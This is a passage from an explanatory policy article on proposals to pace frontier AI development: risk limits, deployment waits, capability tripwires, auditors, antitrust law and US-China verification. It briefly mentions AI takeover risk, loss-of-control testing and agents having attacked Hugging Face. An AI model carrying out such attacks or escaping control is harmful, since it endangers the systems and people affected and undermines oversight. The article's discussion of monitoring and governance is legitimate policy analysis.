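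The group acknowledges that even a 1% risk is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group still considers a risk limit the best option in principle, because a company could go faster if it found a safer method. But aviation regulators have records of many flights and failures, whereas nobody has observed an AI takeover, so the choice of assessors could determine the result.

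### Waiting instead of scoring

The remaining option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's version shortens the wait to 60 to 90 days. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work.

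A laboratory can continue its research during the wait, but only with older models. The effect of the wait depends on how much worse those models are. If the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year and time horizons double every four months, each wait adds the following lag.

| Wait | Lag in ECI points | Reduction in the helper's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | 8% |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 29% |
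| 90 days | 3.7 | 40% |
| 9 months | 11 | 79% |

Anthropic's 14-day lag sets it back by less than the usual error in an ECI score, but a nine-month lag would be a serious handicap. The lag also grows as progress speeds up, so the rule has its largest effect in a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project hopes that this will appeal to sceptics, who expect no such acceleration and so would expect the rule to be little burden. Customers would also get new models before laboratories could use them for research, which reverses the usual order.

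An auditor can check dates in training records far more easily than a risk estimate. But "finished training" is ambiguous when a developer keeps updating a model, and auditors would still have to decide which uses count as AI research. Anthropic's version covers only new models that advance the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Somebody has to measure capability to identify those models, so the wait still requires a metric.

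### Tripwires and aggregate limits

The main alternative to an aggregate limit is a set of tripwires, which are thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place or stop if a model reaches a tripwire.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends commitments of this kind even when they are vague and poorly justified. Rigorous research on AI risk could take decades, so he wants companies to adopt rough versions early and improve them with experience, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should then watch whether companies revise their commitments and resolve the open questions. This advice is sensible for voluntary commitments but harder to apply to a law with penalties, because companies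 need to know what the law requires.

Amodei's earlier proposals also focused on specific dangers. In June he called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's legislative framework would start with compute thresholds and eventually replace them with capability thresholds.

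The best argument for tripwires is that they identify both the harm and the remedy, which a score of 165 on the ECI does not. If a model can break into well-defended networks, for example, its developer can restrict who uses that ability while hospitals continue using the model to read scans.

Aggregate limits work better than tripwires for specific abilities when nobody has foreseen the danger, because a regulator can set a tripwire only for an ability that somebody has thought of and knows how to test. Fast progress also makes known dangers worse, because defenders have less time. Claude Mythos greatly improved on earlier models' hacking skills, and the Institute for Progress worries that automated research could produce jumps that large every week or even every day. A test for one ability would not show that such jumps were coming more often.

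The two methods work better together, because the pace of progress determines how early a warning must come. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build. If the frontier rises by 15 points a year, work has to start 7.5 points before the dangerous ability appears, and at 30 points a year, 15 points before. An index can be used to set that margin and the frequency of testing, while the results of tests for specific abilities determine what the developer must do. Using both methods takes more work than using either alone, but nobody has to treat a general score as proof of danger.

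The Institute for Progress also argues that concrete thresholds help politically, because people who doubt that AI will ever speed up research much can accept a strict rule that applies only if it does. However, people may still disagree later about whether a company has crossed the threshold, as they did over Anthropic's threshold for twofold acceleration.

### Who could collect the figures

A collector needs legal power, access to unreleased models, skilled staff and independence from the companies. No existing body has all four.

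| Collector | What it can compel today |
|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Nothing, since developers cooperate voluntarily |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing, since it also tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | Documents, access for evaluations, and corrective measures, backed by fines |
| Embedded evaluators such as METR | Only what their contracts allow |
| Auditors under state law | Nothing yet, as Illinois's audits start in 2028 |
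| Auditors under the White House accord | Nothing, since the accord is voluntary |
| An international body | Nothing, since no such body exists |

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and request access that includes source code. It can also restrict a model or remove it from the European market. But these powers are weakest over models that a laboratory uses only for its own research, because the Act itself is weakest there.

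CAISI is closer to the laboratories, but it lacks the authority and resources for the job. The Institute for Progress recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and that it have a staff of 184. The institute also wants CAISI to place people inside the companies and report directly to a senior official. The AI Futures Project notes that an agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. CAISI is independent of the laboratories, but it is part of an administration whose president opposes slowing AI down, which could affect what it measures or publishes.

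The UK AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models, including for cybersecurity, than most public bodies. A US laboratory's rivals might also see it as more neutral than an American agency. But the institute can't force an American company to let its staff in, and a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating.

Embedded evaluators have the best access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as employees to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that laboratories are giving evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Redactions also limited METR's access in its earlier inspection of Anthropic.

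METR's independence is also a concern. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These connections do not show that METR's findings are biased, and METR has criticised Anthropic publicly, but a rival laboratory or a foreign government would want an evaluator without them.

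Anthropic's framework would partly remedy this by requiring developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and by using a rating and assignment system to prevent them from choosing a lenient one. Assignment matters more than the ban on ties, because an evaluator that depends on being chosen again has a reason to please the company even if it owns no shares in it.

The California and New York laws require safety frameworks that also cover models developers use internally. But the Institute for Progress points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July, would require developers to report such incidents within 72 hours and submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

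The White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies can withdraw without legal penalty. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

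His second essay suggests a more promising arrangement, in which government agencies or testers they license would examine models, and the government could block training or use. This would combine the state's legal power with expertise that is now mostly in nonprofits and companies, but it requires legislation. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate from January. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably achievable but overriding a veto would be very hard. He sees more hope for narrower measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

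### Why laboratories can't simply agree

Amodei's second step is for competitors to slow down together, which is risky under US antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some of these agreements, including price fixing and bare restrictions on output, as illegal whatever their justification. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. An agreement not to build better models for a while could count as a restriction on output.

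Laboratories that agree to slow down for safety may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition was harmful. The laboratories would be making a similar argument.

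AI companies could reduce the antitrust risk by funding safety research jointly while each set its own timetable. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view this very differently from a collective slowdown, but joint research wouldn't pace AI development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives such research partial protection. Amodei has suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. A waiver from Congress would be safer than an informal assurance from the Justice Department, because private companies and state governments can also bring antitrust cases.

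The simplest solution is for the law to set the limit. Companies would then obey a regulator instead of making an agreement with each other, and the rule would also bind those that refused to cooperate. Until then, each company can admit evaluators on its own, as Anthropic has done. If an independent collector reported only whether each company had complied, rivals would also not need to exchange their training plans, an exchange that could itself create antitrust problems.

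### Whether China would follow

Many opponents say that pacing in America would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, and the Institute for Progress puts the gap at about eight months. But Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods discovered in the United States. If American progress stopped, they would have less to copy, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they would take about a year to catch up.

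Pacing might even preserve the lead if it gave American companies time to improve their security. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, China might also obtain any more powerful model that an American company rushed to build. This argument depends on companies using the time to improve security, so a rule that only slowed training would not be enough.

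Even on these estimates, the United States could slow down alone for only about a year. Amodei wants to lengthen that period by denying China chips and chipmaking equipment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he urged Congress to pass three bills to tighten controls on these exports. Wiblin argues that stronger controls would improve America's bargaining position in any treaty talks. By the logic of the repeated game, they would also make an unrestrained race less attractive to China, just as American shipbuilding made a naval race less attractive to Japan in 1922.

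They also make it easier for China to dismiss pacing as an American tactic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and keep it out of global AI governance. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should accept a common pace while the other side tries to widen its lead.

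After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A common limit would require much more than the incident channel, which needs no aggregate measure because each side only has to report that something has happened.

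The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying compliance. Possible tools include devices that infer a data centre's activity from its power use, and spot checks that repeat a small sample of its computations. Another is an AI inspector that reads secret records, reports only whether the other side has complied, and then has its memory wiped. In principle this would keep inspections from revealing too much, but both sides would have to trust the inspector.

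None of these tools is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. The institute warns that without better verification, a deal to pace AI could turn into a deal to pause it, because inspectors can more easily confirm that a data centre has shut down than check what a working one is doing. It cites Project Vela, the American research programme for monitoring compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Intelligence agencies would also have to look for undeclared data centres, since a device inside a registered site can't detect chips elsewhere.

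### The case against pacing

Some opponents see pacing as a way for today's leading developers to protect themselves. The American Conservative calls it a cartel, and The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence the standards more easily than newcomers. The objection is strongest against licences and audits that every developer must pay for, and weaker against a ceiling on frontier capability, which would restrain the leaders first and let smaller companies catch up. But the leaders would still help write the rules, and a ceiling would stop newcomers from overtaking them with a better model.

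Others fear the regulator more than the companies. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but has no plan for aligning the officials who could shut it down. The AI Futures Project concedes that a government could abuse risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Limits on the use of computing power apply equally to everyone and make favouritism easier to spot. This is a good reason to prefer a crude number to expert judgement, even when the judgement might be more accurate.

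Refusing to regulate can also concentrate power. The Institute for Progress warns that if a company automates its research and keeps the results to itself, the gap between its internal models and publicly available ones could give it great economic or political advantages. Requiring companies to release models before using them for research would narrow that gap, but it would also spread dangerous abilities sooner.

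The Blaze also points to past warnings that proved wrong. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. That model now looks primitive, and the predicted harm didn't happen. This is a fair reason to demand evidence before restricting a technology that might help cure diseases. But the evidence for acting is stronger now than it was in 2019, because agents have actually attacked Hugging Face.

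The Institute for Progress answers the worry about lost benefits by proposing that laboratories move resources from the riskiest research to spreading existing AI more widely. It believes that research could advance much faster than it does today even if it is paced. That should reassure people who want cures soon, but it will worry anyone who thinks progress is already too fast.

Voluntary restraint also has the weakness that not everyone joins in. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last less than two weeks before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Alberto quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins".

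Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. Zvi points out that this leaves open whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone.

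Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI thinks the 60- to 90-day wait is too short, and says that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a future model might do. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Their objection also applies to the risk limit that their own organisation considered the best option in August.

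Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted is the company's own draft with the imminent-threat test, which would also have overridden some state laws. He proposes writing a strong bill based on the essay and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
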